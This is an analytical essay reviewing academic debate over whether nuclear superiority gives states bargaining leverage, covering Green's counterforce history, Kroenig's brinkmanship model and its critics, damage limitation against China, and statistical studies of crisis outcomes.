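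Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) is the most thorough challenge to this explanation. He read about 20,000 pages of documents, mostly from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations, and found that civilian leaders wanted the competition and that domestic pressures more often held it back than drove it. Under Carter, the Air Force was willing to give up nearly all its ability to destroy hardened targets such as missile silos to keep its new bomber, the B-1. Carter took office keen on arms control, but his administration turned towards counterforce within about a year.

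Green also thinks this explains what American leaders wanted from arms control. The Soviet Union was good at building many weapons and the United States at building better ones, so Washington tried to limit numbers but not quality. Nixon and his advisers rejected a moratorium on testing missiles with several independently aimed warheads, partly because they feared that Congress would never let them resume testing, even if the Soviets cheated.

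Sagan replies that the military had more influence than Green admits. In the 1970s civilian officials told the war planners to prepare strikes that would spare Soviet cities, so that Moscow would have a reason to spare American ones. Officials discovered in the 1980s that the planners had defined "city" in such a way that these strikes would have destroyed all the cities anyway. Green answers in the same roundtable that civilians wanted flexible plans for fighting a nuclear war, while the military preferred a single huge attack. He seems right about this episode, which shows that the planners disobeyed but not that they drove the arms race.

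Glaser has a better objection. Presidents needed the Senate to ratify arms control treaties, and they believed the Senate would want the Joint Chiefs' approval, so the military could influence a treaty without giving an order. But Glaser agrees that the civilians strongly supported counterforce, and he calls their support a puzzle.

### How secure was the Soviet force?

Green's solution to the puzzle is that American leaders had good reason to doubt that mutual vulnerability would last. Most scholars thought that missile submarines and mobile land missiles were almost impossible to find, but Austin Long and Green had already argued in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that the United States had learned to track both. In a passage quoted in a review for ISSF, an online forum on international security, they called this intelligence "far better than most knowledgeable experts have believed".

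A former senior intelligence official told Long and Green that during the 1970s the United States could have "taken out the entire deployed" Soviet fleet of missile submarines "on a signal". Documents from the period suggest that Soviet land missiles were in growing danger too. A National Security Council study in 1972 found that if the Minuteman missile had a more accurate warhead, an American strike might leave only 35 Soviet land-based missiles. In 1976 State Department officials expected that by the mid-1980s, with the new M-X missile, an American first strike could destroy nearly 90 per cent of all Soviet strategic warheads. They called this "a reasonably close approximation of a disarming first strike".

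This evidence is limited because the official is anonymous and the two documents are forecasts of what new weapons might do. The 1972 study also left out submarines, which Green attributes to the extreme secrecy of anti-submarine warfare. The phrase about a disarming strike overstates what the strike would have achieved. The Soviet Union had thousands of strategic warheads, so if more than a tenth of them survived, the United States would have faced several hundred, leaving it in much the same position as the fully vulnerable attacker in the earlier example.

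The Soviet weapons were also not all vulnerable at the same time. Glaser points out that the submarines were easiest to find while the land missiles were still safe in their silos. By the time the silos were becoming vulnerable, the Soviet Union had moved its submarines to protected waters near home and was starting to deploy mobile missiles. Green agrees that mutual vulnerability lasted throughout the Cold War, and he quotes many American leaders who said so.

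Even so, Glaser concedes that Soviet leaders may have had good reason to doubt that they could still retaliate massively in the future. The theory, which he helped develop, held that a superpower that responded to its rival's efforts would remain confident in its ability to retaliate. He now thinks the theory needs qualifying, though how much depends on how close the United States came to escaping mutual vulnerability.

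Lieber and Press go further in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), arguing that later advances have made mutual vulnerability hard to reach and keep. In 2006 they had already claimed that the United States was close to nuclear primacy. Christopher Clary, whom Avey cites, replies that most nuclear-armed states would still struggle to find their rivals' mobile missiles, and that a clever defender can make the search harder.

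American leaders sometimes worried about their own forces when they had little reason to. In the late 1970s, many feared that Soviet missiles could destroy the American land-based missiles in their silos. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) recounts that American bombers and submarines could still have destroyed "more than 70 percent of the Soviet economic value" without them. Critics of the SALT II arms control treaty argued that a president left with weapons suited only to hitting cities would not dare to use them, because the Soviet Union could then hit American cities in return. This fear helped persuade the United States to seek land-based missiles that could survive an attack and then destroy Soviet silos. Glaser and Jervis would call that a mistake, but the critics knew that the United States could physically retaliate and questioned whether its threat to do so was credible.

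### Can competition pay if nobody escapes?

Green mainly argues that it was worthwhile for the United States to try to escape vulnerability, though he does not claim that it ever succeeded. The attempt could force the Soviet Union to spend money on protecting its weapons, reassure allies, make Moscow more cautious about starting crises and push it towards quiet diplomatic concessions. Henry Kissinger believed that better counterforce would help hold NATO together and divert Soviet defence spending.

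Writing with Talmadge and colleagues, Fiona Cunningham points out that the American leaders in Green's book never explain why the Soviets would back down in a crisis while they could still destroy a handful of American cities. Green replies that the peacetime benefits of superiority need no such explanation, because it is enough that the rival worries about its future ability to retaliate. But by Cunningham's account, he also accepts that his evidence does not challenge nuclear revolution theory's claim about who wins crises.

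Perkovich thinks the record shows that superiority gave neither side any bargaining power. He finds that the nuclear balance had almost no effect on the Vietnam peace talks, the 1973 Middle East war, Angola, Ethiopia, El Salvador or the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. He also criticises Green for leaving out Nixon's failed nuclear alert of 1969. The list is a useful corrective to the abstract talk in Green's documents, but it is a weak test because neither superpower had a clear overall lead in the 1970s, and few leaders would have risked nuclear war over Angola however many warheads they had. Jervis had expected any crises to occur mostly in places like these and to be started by local actors, and Perkovich notes that Green stopped quoting him just before that sentence.

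### Is the United States the exception?

Avey's other reply to the critics is that the pressure to compete is uneven. Britain and France have behaved much as nuclear revolution theorists would advise, and most nuclear-armed states have modest forces and policies. Cunningham says that a book on Chinese nuclear strategy could have been called *The Revolution that Succeeded*. Green admits that China's Cold War policy puzzles him and that his theory cannot explain it. He also accepts that if China stops well short of being able to destroy the United States as a society, his theory will have failed in that case.

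The United States has competed hardest, even though oceans and weak neighbours make its homeland the safest of any nuclear-armed state. Green and Avey both attribute this to its foreign policy. The United States has promised to defend allies far from its own shores and close to its rivals, who will usually care more about their own region. Nuclear revolution theorists would expect Washington to lose such contests of resolve. Green thinks that American leaders sought superiority to make up for this disadvantage, and that a government that wants to avoid an arms race should probably reduce its commitments instead. He does not think it is a coincidence that Glaser, one of the theory's main defenders, has also argued for ending the American commitment to Taiwan.

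## How could a larger arsenal raise the risk a state will accept?

Green thinks the United States sought superiority mostly for what it could gain in peacetime. Kroenig argues that superiority also helps a state win crises, even against a rival that can retaliate. He made the argument in his 2013 article and expanded it in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018). He starts from the same game of brinkmanship that nuclear revolution theorists accept but drops the assumption that a nuclear war would be equally bad for both sides.

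### Changing one number in the formula

A state with more warheads can aim more of them at its rival's missiles, bombers and submarine bases, so it expects fewer of the rival's warheads to land on its own cities. It can also do more damage to the rival. In the formula for resolve, R = (w − s) / (w − d), both effects change *d*, the value of disaster, making it less bad for the superior state and worse for the inferior one. A state that expects to lose less in a war will accept a higher risk of one.

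In the invented figures below, winning is worth 10 to both sides.

| Case | Stronger side | Weaker side | More resolute side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal stakes, moderate losses | Conceding −10, disaster −100: R = 18% | Conceding −10, disaster −200: R = 9.5% | Stronger |
| Same losses, but conceding costs the weaker side more | Conceding −10, disaster −100: R = 18% | Conceding −30, disaster −200: R = 19% | Weaker, just |
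| Equal stakes, enormous losses | Conceding −10, disaster −1,000: R = 2.0% | Conceding −10, disaster −1,100: R = 1.8% | Stronger, just |
| Enormous losses, and conceding costs the weaker side slightly more | Conceding −10, disaster −1,000: R = 2.0% | Conceding −13, disaster −1,100: R = 2.1% | Weaker, just |

Disaster is 100 units worse for the weaker side in every row. This gap lets the stronger side match a rival with up to 1.9 times as much at stake when losses are moderate (210 divided by 110), but only up to 1.1 times as much when they are enormous (1,110 divided by 1,010). Leverage depends on the ratio between the two sides' losses, so the same gap gives the stronger side much less leverage when both would lose a great deal.

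Superiority-brinkmanship theory therefore predicts that superiority can make up for having less at stake, not that the stronger side always wins. Kroenig thinks this is especially useful to the United States, which practises *extended deterrence*, threatening to use its forces to protect its allies as well as itself. He writes that the United States must be ready every day to play up to thirty games of brinkmanship, for example against Russia on behalf of Estonia. Russia probably cares more about Estonia than the United States does. A better arsenal could cancel most of that disadvantage if the real losses look like those in the first two rows, but very little of it if they look like those in the last two.

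Greater resolve doesn't necessarily make a state safer. Multiplying R by (w − d) gives (w − s), so a state that goes right up to its limit accepts the same expected loss however good its forces are. In the first row, an 18 per cent chance of losing 110 points and a 9.5 per cent chance of losing 210 points both give an expected loss of about 20 points. Robert Powell argued similarly in 2003 that a United States made less vulnerable by missile defence would press harder in crises, and might therefore become more likely to suffer a nuclear attack.

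Nobody in the debate disputes the basic logic. In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 25* (2019), a discussion of Kroenig's book by Goldgeier, Glaser and colleagues, Charles Glaser calls this logic correct but unoriginal. He says that more powerful states get better bargains, and that mutual vulnerability is an extreme case in which neither side has more of the relevant power. Kroenig welcomes this as a concession that his theory is the general one. But he overstates Glaser's position when he says Glaser accepts that even Russia and the United States are not mutually vulnerable today. Glaser said only that this would arguably follow from Kroenig's own damage estimates, which Glaser thinks are poor.

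### When a state would sooner fight than concede

R equals 1 when disaster is as bad as conceding. If a state values conceding at −10 and war at −8, R is 20/18, or 111 per cent. A risk cannot exceed 100 per cent, so this result means the state would choose certain war over backing down. Because it can credibly threaten to attack, it no longer needs a threat that leaves something to chance.

Kroenig's own model stops applying at this point, because a state with R above 1 can deliberately choose war. He distinguishes his model from the standard bargaining theory of war on the grounds that neither government has that option in brinkmanship. The stronger state is now like any strong army facing a weak one, and its rival has to consider its own losses if attacked.

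Superiority would have to be almost perfect to bring a state to this point in an ordinary dispute. Even after the disarming strike in the earlier example, which left about one warhead to land, the attacker would probably lose a city, and few governments would prefer that to conceding over a third country. High stakes can also push a state past the limit. Suppose war is worth −200 to a weaker state, and its leaders value conceding at −250 because they expect it to end their regime and probably their lives. Their R is 260/210, or 124 per cent. A rival's advantage in warheads will not frighten such a government into conceding unless it also makes war much worse for that government.

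### How much would each side lose?

Since leverage depends on the ratio of losses, Kroenig needs to show that the losses would differ. His book estimates how many warheads would land, how many cities they would hit and how many people they would kill in nuclear wars between the United States and each of Russia, China and North Korea. Kroenig devised the targeting rules himself and modeled the explosions with NUKEMAP, an online simulator by the historian Alex Wellerstein. According to Glaser, Kroenig finds that a Russian retaliatory strike would destroy twelve American cities. Rachel Whitlark, another reviewer in the roundtable, reports that Kroenig counts no North Korean warheads as able to reach the United States.

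The Russian figure is surprisingly low for so large an arsenal, so it must depend heavily on how many warheads would survive an American strike and what Russia would aim them at. If Kroenig is right, the United States can already partly limit the damage it would suffer in a war with Russia, much like the attacker in the earlier example that would have suffered 24 hits. The North Korean figure of zero also depends on judgement. Some officials had said that North Korea could hit the American mainland, but Kroenig dismissed this as a cautious planning assumption. Whitlark replies that a book meant to guide future policy should have allowed for North Korea acquiring that ability.

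The casualty estimates are also crude. T. Negeen Pegahi points out that Kroenig counts everyone living in the cities hit, which overstates the immediate deaths. Glaser thinks the estimates understate the total harm of a large war because they leave out most of the aftermath. An attack that destroyed power stations, ports and communications could collapse the whole economy, and people would keep dying from hunger and disease. As far as he knows, no unclassified study has estimated these effects comprehensively. He also objects that Kroenig made no estimates for the height of the Cold War, though many of the crises in Kroenig's data come from that period and its huge arsenals would have been the hardest test.

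Pegahi also questions what *d* should measure. If a country of one billion people would lose 34 million in a nuclear war and a country of 100 million would lose 33 million, Kroenig's measure makes the smaller country superior, because it would lose a million fewer people. But it would lose a third of its population, against about 3 per cent for the larger one. Leaders who care about whether their country could recover would rank the larger country as superior, which reverses the prediction about who gives way.

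She adds that leaders have reason to care about their own losses but not about how those losses compare with the other side's. The theory has a good answer, which is that even if each leader thinks only about his own country's losses, the side that would lose more will still stop sooner, so the comparison affects the outcome.

### Can leaders tell two catastrophes apart?

Kroenig compares a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. He expects the driver of the smaller car to swerve first, even if a crash would be disastrous for both. Pegahi asks why the driver of the larger car would be more willing to die just because her repair bill would be smaller. Glaser makes the same point about countries. He accepts that one warhead is very different from ten, but he thinks that once tens, and certainly once hundreds, have exploded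 over major cities, the differences between attacks are likely to be illusory.

Kroenig answers that there is no threshold beyond which leaders stop caring about additional damage. Glaser himself expects millions of survivors, and Kroenig argues that any president would want more. Kroenig also asks how much risk leaders would run past Glaser's threshold, which can't be zero because the superpowers ran some risk at the height of the Cold War. He thinks it is simpler to assume that leaders become more cautious as the expected damage rises, as long as they have something left to lose.

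The question about risk does not weaken Glaser's argument. If extra damage stops mattering beyond some point, *d* stops falling and R stays at the level it had reached, which can be small but above zero. Simplicity is also a poor guide to how a president would feel about losing a hundred million people.

Kroenig's point about the survivors is stronger, but it doesn't show that superiority gives a state much bargaining leverage. Suppose that leaders value every life equally, and that one country would lose 100 million people and its rival 110 million. The ten million lives matter enormously, but with equal stakes the first country's resolve would be only about a tenth higher than its rival's. Kroenig can therefore be right that there is no threshold beyond which more deaths stop mattering, while nuclear revolution theorists are nearly right about bargaining. His theory predicts strong leverage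 only if one side would lose several times as much as the other.

He also appeals to what leaders did. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger worried about waning American superiority in the early 1970s, when the Soviet Union had over ten thousand warheads. In 1979, when it had over twenty thousand, Harold Brown, the secretary of defence, told Congress that the United States should still target Soviet nuclear forces to limit the damage of a war. This is good evidence that officials saw a difference between very bad outcomes and would make sacrifices to avoid the worse one. It doesn't show that any of them would have run a greater risk of war because of that difference.

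### Why would the weaker side enter a crisis?

A state that was certain to lose would stay out of a crisis, but stakes vary, so the weaker side sometimes has greater resolve. Suppose that in each dispute, each side's stakes (w − s) are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If disaster is worth −100 to the stronger state and −200 to the weaker one, the weaker state is more resolute in about 26 per cent of disputes. If the values are −1,000 and −1,100, it is more resolute in about 45 per cent. A weaker state with high stakes has good reason to stand firm, and one with lower stakes may hope its opponent will believe they are high.

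Kroenig expects weaker states to start fewer crises. In a 2017 letter, he claimed that no nuclear-armed state had ever made a militarised compellent threat against a nuclear-superior one. This claim depends heavily on what counts as such a threat. Whitlark points out that China started the 1969 border clashes against a much stronger Soviet Union, a case that Kroenig's own book uses as support. Superiority-brinkmanship theory is compatible with this case because China's leaders may have cared more about the dispute than Soviet leaders did. This makes the theory as hard to refute with a few cases as nuclear revolution theory.

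### What if using more force raises the risk?

In the standard game, a state raises the risk of war without improving its chances of winning a fight. But real governments often put pressure on a rival by sending troops, ships or aircraft. A larger force is more likely to succeed if the rival resists, but also more likely to set off a nuclear war. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), Powell built this trade-off into a modified version of the game. He noted that military strength had played almost no role in earlier models "largely by assumption".

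That admission helps Kroenig, because it means the earlier models never showed that superiority was useless. The same caution applies to his own model, in which superiority matters because he lets *d* differ.

A simple example, much cruder than Powell's model, shows how the trade-off might work. A state can seize some territory with a small force or a large one. If the rival resists, the small force carries a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war and wins 40 per cent of the time when nuclear war is avoided. The large force carries a 20 per cent risk and wins 80 per cent of the time when nuclear war is avoided. If victory is worth 10, defeat −10 and nuclear war −100, the small force is worth about −7 and the large one about −15, worse than conceding, so the state should send the small force. If the state could limit damage enough to make nuclear war worth only −20, the small force would be worth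 about −3 and the large one about +1, so it should send the large one. The two forces are equally good when nuclear war is worth about −45.

In this example, a nuclear advantage lets a state use more of its conventional strength. Kroenig's argument leaves this out but could easily be extended to cover it. The advantage would make no difference unless the state could greatly limit damage.

Powell's main result is that the more likely the defender is to be the more resolute side, the less military power the challenger brings to bear. This fits nuclear revolution theory fairly well, since it implies that a state facing a determined rival will hold back forces it could have used. The result also gives military power a role in crises that doesn't depend on who would suffer less in a nuclear war.

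*Threading the Needle* (2025) takes up the same dilemma. One of its two conditions for successful coercion is that the challenger has a limited conventional option, meaning an operation that can succeed without reaching the level of escalation the challenger wants to avoid. A state with such an option could pressure a nuclear-armed rival without having a better nuclear arsenal.

### Could the United States limit damage against China?

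Kroenig's theory gives a state useful advice only if the state can buy a noticeable reduction in its losses. In 2016 Glaser and Steve Fetter, a public policy scholar, argued that the United States could not preserve an ability to limit damage in a nuclear war with China for long and should stop trying. Brendan Green and Austin Long wrote a letter in response, Kroenig wrote another, and Glaser and Fetter replied to both (Green, Long et al. 2017).

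The technical dispute is mainly about China's mobile missiles, which travel on large trucks. Glaser and Fetter had argued that China could hide them with decoys, jam American radar satellites and operate in mountains that block the satellites' view. Green and Long accused them of the "fallacy of the last move", which means assuming that the other side could not respond to a countermeasure. Sensors that compare many wavelengths might tell a decoy from a real launcher. Mountain roads are few and steep, so a truck the Americans found there would be a slow target. Crews also have to communicate about fuel, halts and rest, and staying silent gets harder as a war goes on.

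Glaser and Fetter answered with a calculation that assumes a launcher can drive across the flat parts of the Gobi Desert at 65 kilometres an hour and that American warheads take thirty minutes to arrive. In that time the launcher could reach anywhere in an area of about 3,300 square kilometres. If the United States fired all 1,490 ballistic missile warheads in its New START force, they could cover between 25,000 and 60,000 square kilometres, enough to destroy 8 to 20 launchers.

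This assumes that the United States knows where every launcher is when it fires but can't redirect its warheads in flight. If it could track the launchers and steer warheads towards them, it would need far fewer warheads. Glaser and Fetter say that Washington has avoided equipping its missiles to receive information after launch, for fear that an enemy would jam the signal or even redirect a warhead. Their fast, blast-resistant launcher is also hypothetical, a design they say "should be possible to build". They concede that swarms of small satellites would make mobile missiles harder to hide.

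Even if the United States could find China's nuclear weapons, China would have two other responses. It could launch on warning, firing as soon as its sensors detected an incoming attack, or give commanders authority in advance to fire without asking. Green and Long doubt that an authoritarian government would do either. Soviet civilian leaders hated the idea of delegating authority, and their procedures required at least three members of the high command to authorise a launch. Glaser and Fetter reply that China could reasonably decide to run the greater risk of an accidental launch. The Belfer Center policy brief *Forgoing U.S. Damage-Limitation against China's Nuclear Weapons* also finds that the United States is unlikely to keep its damage-limitation capability if China adopts appropriate countermeasures and good operating practices. Green and Long argue largely that China might not. Glaser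 and Fetter seem more likely to be right over the long run, since China is rich and has strong reasons to try, but China might take years to adopt the measures available to it.

The two sides disagreed less about the political effects of being able to limit damage. Green and Long argue that even an uncertain ability to do so can bring leverage, because the rival only has to believe that the stronger state might gamble on it when desperate. Glaser and Fetter agree that large differences in vulnerability affect bargaining and that an uncertain capability can have some effect, but they think the effect would be small while the United States remained highly vulnerable.

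Both positions are reasonable under the formula. Suppose that a strike has a 30 per cent chance of limiting disaster to −100 and otherwise leaves it at −1,000. The average is −730, which gives an R of 2.7 per cent. That is about a third higher than the 2.0 per cent for a state with no chance of limiting the damage, but far below the 18 per cent that a strike certain to work would give.

Green and Long also thought they had found a contradiction in Glaser and Fetter's argument. Glaser and Fetter say that the threat of limited American nuclear strikes would already deter China from starting a limited nuclear war, so damage limitation would add little. They also warn that damage limitation could push China into using nuclear weapons early. Green and Long ask why China would be pushed into this if it were already deterred. Glaser and Fetter answer that China would *probably* be deterred, but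 might not be in a war over something vital, such as Taiwan, and that the threat to its arsenal would then give it a reason to strike sooner. This answer is consistent, but it means the danger arises mostly in the same rare wars in which Green and Long expect damage limitation to help.

Glaser and Fetter's strongest objection is that trying to limit damage may make war more likely, by worsening relations and giving both sides reasons to fire early. Even ignoring the financial cost, which they say could reach hundreds of billions of dollars a decade, a programme that cut the damage of a war by a tenth would reduce the expected damage only if it raised the probability of war by less than about a ninth. At high levels of destruction, they think the benefit is too modest to outweigh the added risk of war. Green and Long doubt that restraint would win much goodwill, since many of the sensors needed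 to hunt missiles have other uses, and China would suspect the worst whatever Washington said.

In his letter, Kroenig proposed a compromise in which the United States would accept that China could always retaliate to some degree, but would keep a larger arsenal and some ability to limit damage. He wrote that Chinese participants in unofficial talks had received the idea warmly and that China's leaders wanted only a secure second-strike capability. Such talks are thin evidence of what a government will accept, and it is hard to see how Chinese leaders could feel sure they could retaliate while the United States worked to weaken that ability. Whitlark also criticised Kroenig's book for assuming that later Chinese leaders would be content with a small arsenal, as Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping had been. China has since expanded its arsenal, which suggests that she was right.

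### Does the rival have to notice?

James Lebovic, a political scientist at George Washington University, challenges a different part of the argument in *The False Promise of Superiority* (2023). Even if *d* is less bad for the stronger side and its leaders are more resolved as a result, that side gains leverage only if the rival recognises the advantage, understands the threat and decides to back down. Shimko, Avey and colleagues (2025), in *Roundtable Review 16-33*, summarise why Lebovic thinks this often fails. Messages get muddled, and strategists focus too much on what a rival *can* do, which is easy to count, and too little on what it is likely to do.

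Lebovic also argues that any American nuclear strike would harm the United States by breaking the tradition, kept since 1945, of not using nuclear weapons. In the formula this harm belongs in *d*, even for a state that escapes retaliation. Suppose that after a near-perfect disarming strike disaster is worth −5 to the attacker, while conceding is worth −10, so it would rather fight. If breaking the tradition lowers the value of disaster by another 20, to −25, R falls from above 1 to 57 per cent. The attacker would then prefer conceding to certain disaster, and would again have to rely on risk. Nobody knows how large this harm is, and a government that thought its survival was in danger might ignore it.

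Kroenig's best reply is that governments do watch the nuclear balance. Mark Bell, reviewing Lebovic, finds the criticism largely convincing but thinks policymakers will keep paying attention to capabilities whether or not they should. If leaders on both sides do so, the weaker side may notice the other's advantage. Lebovic is cautious about policy and says there are no clear markers for deciding conclusively between a minimal arsenal and a very large one.

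Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, go further and call both the logic and the evidence for superiority seriously flawed. Their criticism of the logic seems too strong, since even Glaser, who rejects most of Kroenig's conclusions, accepts that a state with much less to lose has an advantage. The evidence is more open to criticism, but Lebovic also has trouble supporting his own case with evidence. Matthew Fuhrmann agrees with Lebovic about superiority but isn't sure that Lebovic's chapter on the Cuban missile crisis supports the claim that superiority brings no coercive advantage.

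## What do statistical studies of nuclear crises show?

Several political scientists have tried to measure how much a nuclear advantage helps by counting who won past confrontations. The two best-known counts appeared in the January 2013 issue of the journal *International Organization* and seem to contradict each other. Kroenig reported, in the article that set out his theory, that the state with more nuclear weapons was far more likely to win a crisis. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reported that nuclear weapons do not help a state get its demands met, however many it has.

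### Two counts

In the International Crisis Behavior project's data set, Kroenig found 20 crises between 1945 and 2001 with nuclear-armed states on opposite sides. These crises included 26 pairs of opponents. He entered each pair twice, once from each state's point of view, which gave him 52 observations, or "directed dyads." For each one, he recorded whether the state had more warheads than its opponent and whether it achieved its basic goals. He counted compromises and stalemates as failures.

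The superior state won in 14 of the 26 pairs, or 54 per cent, and the inferior state in 4, or 15 per cent. In many crises neither side achieved its goals. Kroenig then used a statistical model to account for other influences, including conventional strength, second-strike capability and the stakes. In the model, an inferior state has a 6 per cent chance of winning and a superior state has a 64 per cent chance. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his 2018 book, he repeated the analysis and wrote that superior states are "over ten times more likely" to achieve their goals. In the raw counts, superior states won three and a half times as often, so the larger figure depends on the model's adjustments.

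Sechser and Fuhrmann used Sechser's Militarized Compellent Threats data set, which lists 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened force to get it. About 30 per cent of the threats succeeded. Most of the states making them had no nuclear weapons. These states succeeded more than 30 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for nuclear-armed states, according to *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part II* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013). After allowing for other influences, Sechser and Fuhrmann found that shows of force during the crisis made success more likely, but that neither having nuclear weapons nor having more of them than the target did.

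They give two reasons why nuclear threats should be unpersuasive. First, nuclear weapons are a poor way to take things. If Pakistan used them against Indian forces in Kashmir, it would kill people it regards as kin and could make some of the land uninhabitable. Second, carrying out the threat would badly hurt the state that made it, since it might bring sanctions, isolation and even military intervention. A state that makes a demand has been living without the thing it wants, so others will doubt that it would accept such harm to get it.

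### Do the studies measure the same thing?

A state can win a crisis without making its opponent do anything. Kroenig counts the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 as an American victory over China, but Sechser and Fuhrmann say that American forces at most deterred an attack. He also counts the Congo crisis of 1964 as an American victory over the Soviet Union, which protested when the United States helped fly in Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, point out that the United States made no demands of the Soviets and won no concessions from them.

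Kroenig (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, replies that it is often hard to tell deterrence from compellence, as in the Cuban crisis, so he prefers to study every serious confrontation between nuclear-armed states. This is a good reason to keep cases that are hard to classify, like Cuba, but it doesn't apply to the Congo, which isn't hard to classify.

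Both results could be true if superiority helps a state keep what it has but not take more. Sechser and Fuhrmann doubt that the American arsenal protected Taiwan. If it did, nuclear revolution theorists would also need to explain how, because they think superiority over a rival that can still retaliate is no more useful for deterring than for compelling.

Kroenig had his own complaints about the threat data, and in his first contribution to the exchange he called the published results "nothing short of bizarre" (Kroenig 2013). He argued that a new measure should broadly agree with established ones, but in these data neither conventional strength nor the stakes predicted who would succeed. In 10 of 29 versions of the analysis, nuclear-armed states did significantly worse than other states. He concluded that the coding must somehow favour weaker states.

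Sechser and Fuhrmann answered that researchers should judge data by how they were collected, not by whether the results are welcome. They added that leaders of weak states often have reasons to resist a strong state, such as protecting their reputation or pleasing voters at home. Kroenig replied that powerful states have reputations and domestic politics too. Sechser and Fuhrmann are right about how to judge data, but Kroenig is right that their reply doesn't explain why weak states would be better at making threats.

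Neither data set is mainly about nuclear threats. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, a 2024 working paper, Downes and Glaser found a spoken or signalled nuclear threat behind a demand for change in only 6 of the 50 threats that nuclear-armed states made in Sechser's data, and in 17 per cent of Kroenig's pairs. The American demands on Serbia in 1999, one of the failures that Sechser and Fuhrmann cite, came with conventional threats only. Such cases can show whether a nuclear arsenal in the background makes a state's demands more persuasive, as many people assume, but not whether nuclear threats work.

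### What counts as superiority?

Kroenig counts a state as superior if it has even one more warhead than its opponent. In *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, Logan (2022) objects to using warhead counts this way. Sechser and Fuhrmann object to how Kroenig counts allies' weapons.

Their example is the Berlin Wall crisis of 1961, in which the Soviet Union prevailed over the United States, Britain and France. The Soviet Union had fewer warheads than the United States, so that pair counts against Kroenig. It had more than Britain or France, so those two pairs count in his favour, although both countries relied on American protection. If we credit Britain and France with the American arsenal in this one crisis, the two Soviet wins over them become wins for the inferior side, and the overall tally changes from 14 wins for the superior side and 4 for the inferior side to 12 and 6. Sechser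 and Fuhrmann say the effect of superiority disappeared when they allowed for alliances throughout.

Kroenig thinks pooling allied arsenals makes no sense. During the Suez crisis of 1956, both Washington and Moscow pressed Britain and France to withdraw, so Britain could hardly have been relying on American weapons. He instead excluded every state that had a nuclear-armed protector, and he reports that his main findings held.

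Each side is right about its own example. A researcher could decide for each crisis whether an ally's weapons were relevant, but this would add judgement calls to a data set that already depends on many.

### The disputes that never became crises

Selection effects could undermine all of these comparisons. Suppose a state makes the same demand in 100 disputes, and its rival cares little about the issue in 40, moderately in 40 and a great deal in 20. The table compares outcomes when the two have equal forces with outcomes when the state making the demand has clearly superior forces. All the numbers are invented.

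| | Disputes | Equal forces | Clear superiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival cares little | 40 | Rival concedes at once | Rival concedes at once |
| Rival cares moderately | 40 | Crisis; state wins 24 | Rival concedes at once |
| Rival cares a great deal | 20 | Crisis; state wins 6 | Crisis; state wins 8 |
| Crises that a researcher sees | | 60 | 20 |
| Crises that the state wins | | 30 of 60 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
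| Disputes in which it gets its way | | 70 of 100 | 88 of 100 |

This state wins 18 more disputes because of its superiority, yet a researcher who looks only at crises may conclude that superiority is a handicap. This could be why weak states seemed to do better in Sechser's data.

Selection effects can also make superiority look more useful than it is. A cautious state with nuclear superiority might start crises only over issues that its rivals hardly care about. It would then win nearly all of them, even if no one considered its arsenal.

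A game theorist who followed the exchange on the blog Duck of Minerva raised a related problem, that strong states can ask for more. For example, two states might each be unsure how determined the other is. The strong one could take 80 per cent of a disputed territory by fighting, so it demands 90 per cent. The weak one could take only 20 per cent, so it demands 30. If each demand has an even chance of being accepted, both states succeed half the time, but the strong one ends up with far more land. Success rates therefore can't measure leverage unless we also know how much each state asked for. No one has a good measure of that, and the game theorist suspected that the question was unanswerable.

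### Does superiority discourage challenges?

If superiority works mainly by preventing crises, it should affect who starts them. Suh (2023), in *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, tested this with new data on the balance of strategic nuclear forces and found that a superior arsenal did not make a nuclear-armed opponent less likely to start a crisis. The result held across several measures of the balance. Suh had expected the balance to matter most at this stage, because states can observe it before they decide to enter a crisis.

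The result counts against Kroenig's expectation that weaker states start fewer crises, and against the idea that superiority has a large effect that we miss because weaker states avoid crises. But it isn't decisive, because superiority could have two effects that cancel out. It may make the weaker state more cautious but also make the stronger state bolder, which could provoke challenges that the weaker state would not otherwise have made. Suh's test also doesn't cover concessions that a state makes without a crisis.

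### Why might a bigger lead help less?

In *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* (2023), Abby Fanlo and Sukin examined how the size of a state's nuclear advantage relates to crisis outcomes. Nobody knows how big a lead has to be before it matters, so they tried every possible threshold, as Sukin explains in the Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (2023). They first counted any lead as superiority, then raised the minimum ratio step by step. At each step they left out the crises between more evenly matched states and compared how often the superior and inferior sides won. They used data up to 2010 from the same crisis project as Kroenig.

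Fanlo and Sukin found, as Kroenig had, that superiority is associated with victory when any lead counts as superiority. When they counted only leads of at least two to one, the advantage disappeared, and with larger gaps superiority was associated with failure. Where one side had at least eighteen times as many weapons, the weaker side deterred its adversary 82 per cent of the time. With a gap of fifty to one, the stronger side failed in every case except, arguably, one. Fanlo and Sukin reran the analysis with six different ways of coding the outcomes, including one that grouped allies together, and large leads never helped.

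Few crises have had gaps this large, so the estimates for them are uncertain. Sukin put the ratio of the American to the Chinese arsenal at roughly eighteen to one in 2023. By SIPRI's count, it is now about six to one.

The link between superiority and victory appears only when the arsenals are of similar size, which is a problem for Kroenig's theory. Under that theory, superiority ought to help most when the lead is biggest, because a larger gap in forces should usually mean a larger gap in expected losses. A lead of 10 or 20 per cent would hardly change what either side could expect to suffer.

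Fanlo and Sukin explain the pattern as a selection effect. A state that risks annihilation in a war will give in before a crisis begins, unless giving in also threatens its existence. A vastly superior state in a crisis is therefore likely to be facing a desperate opponent.

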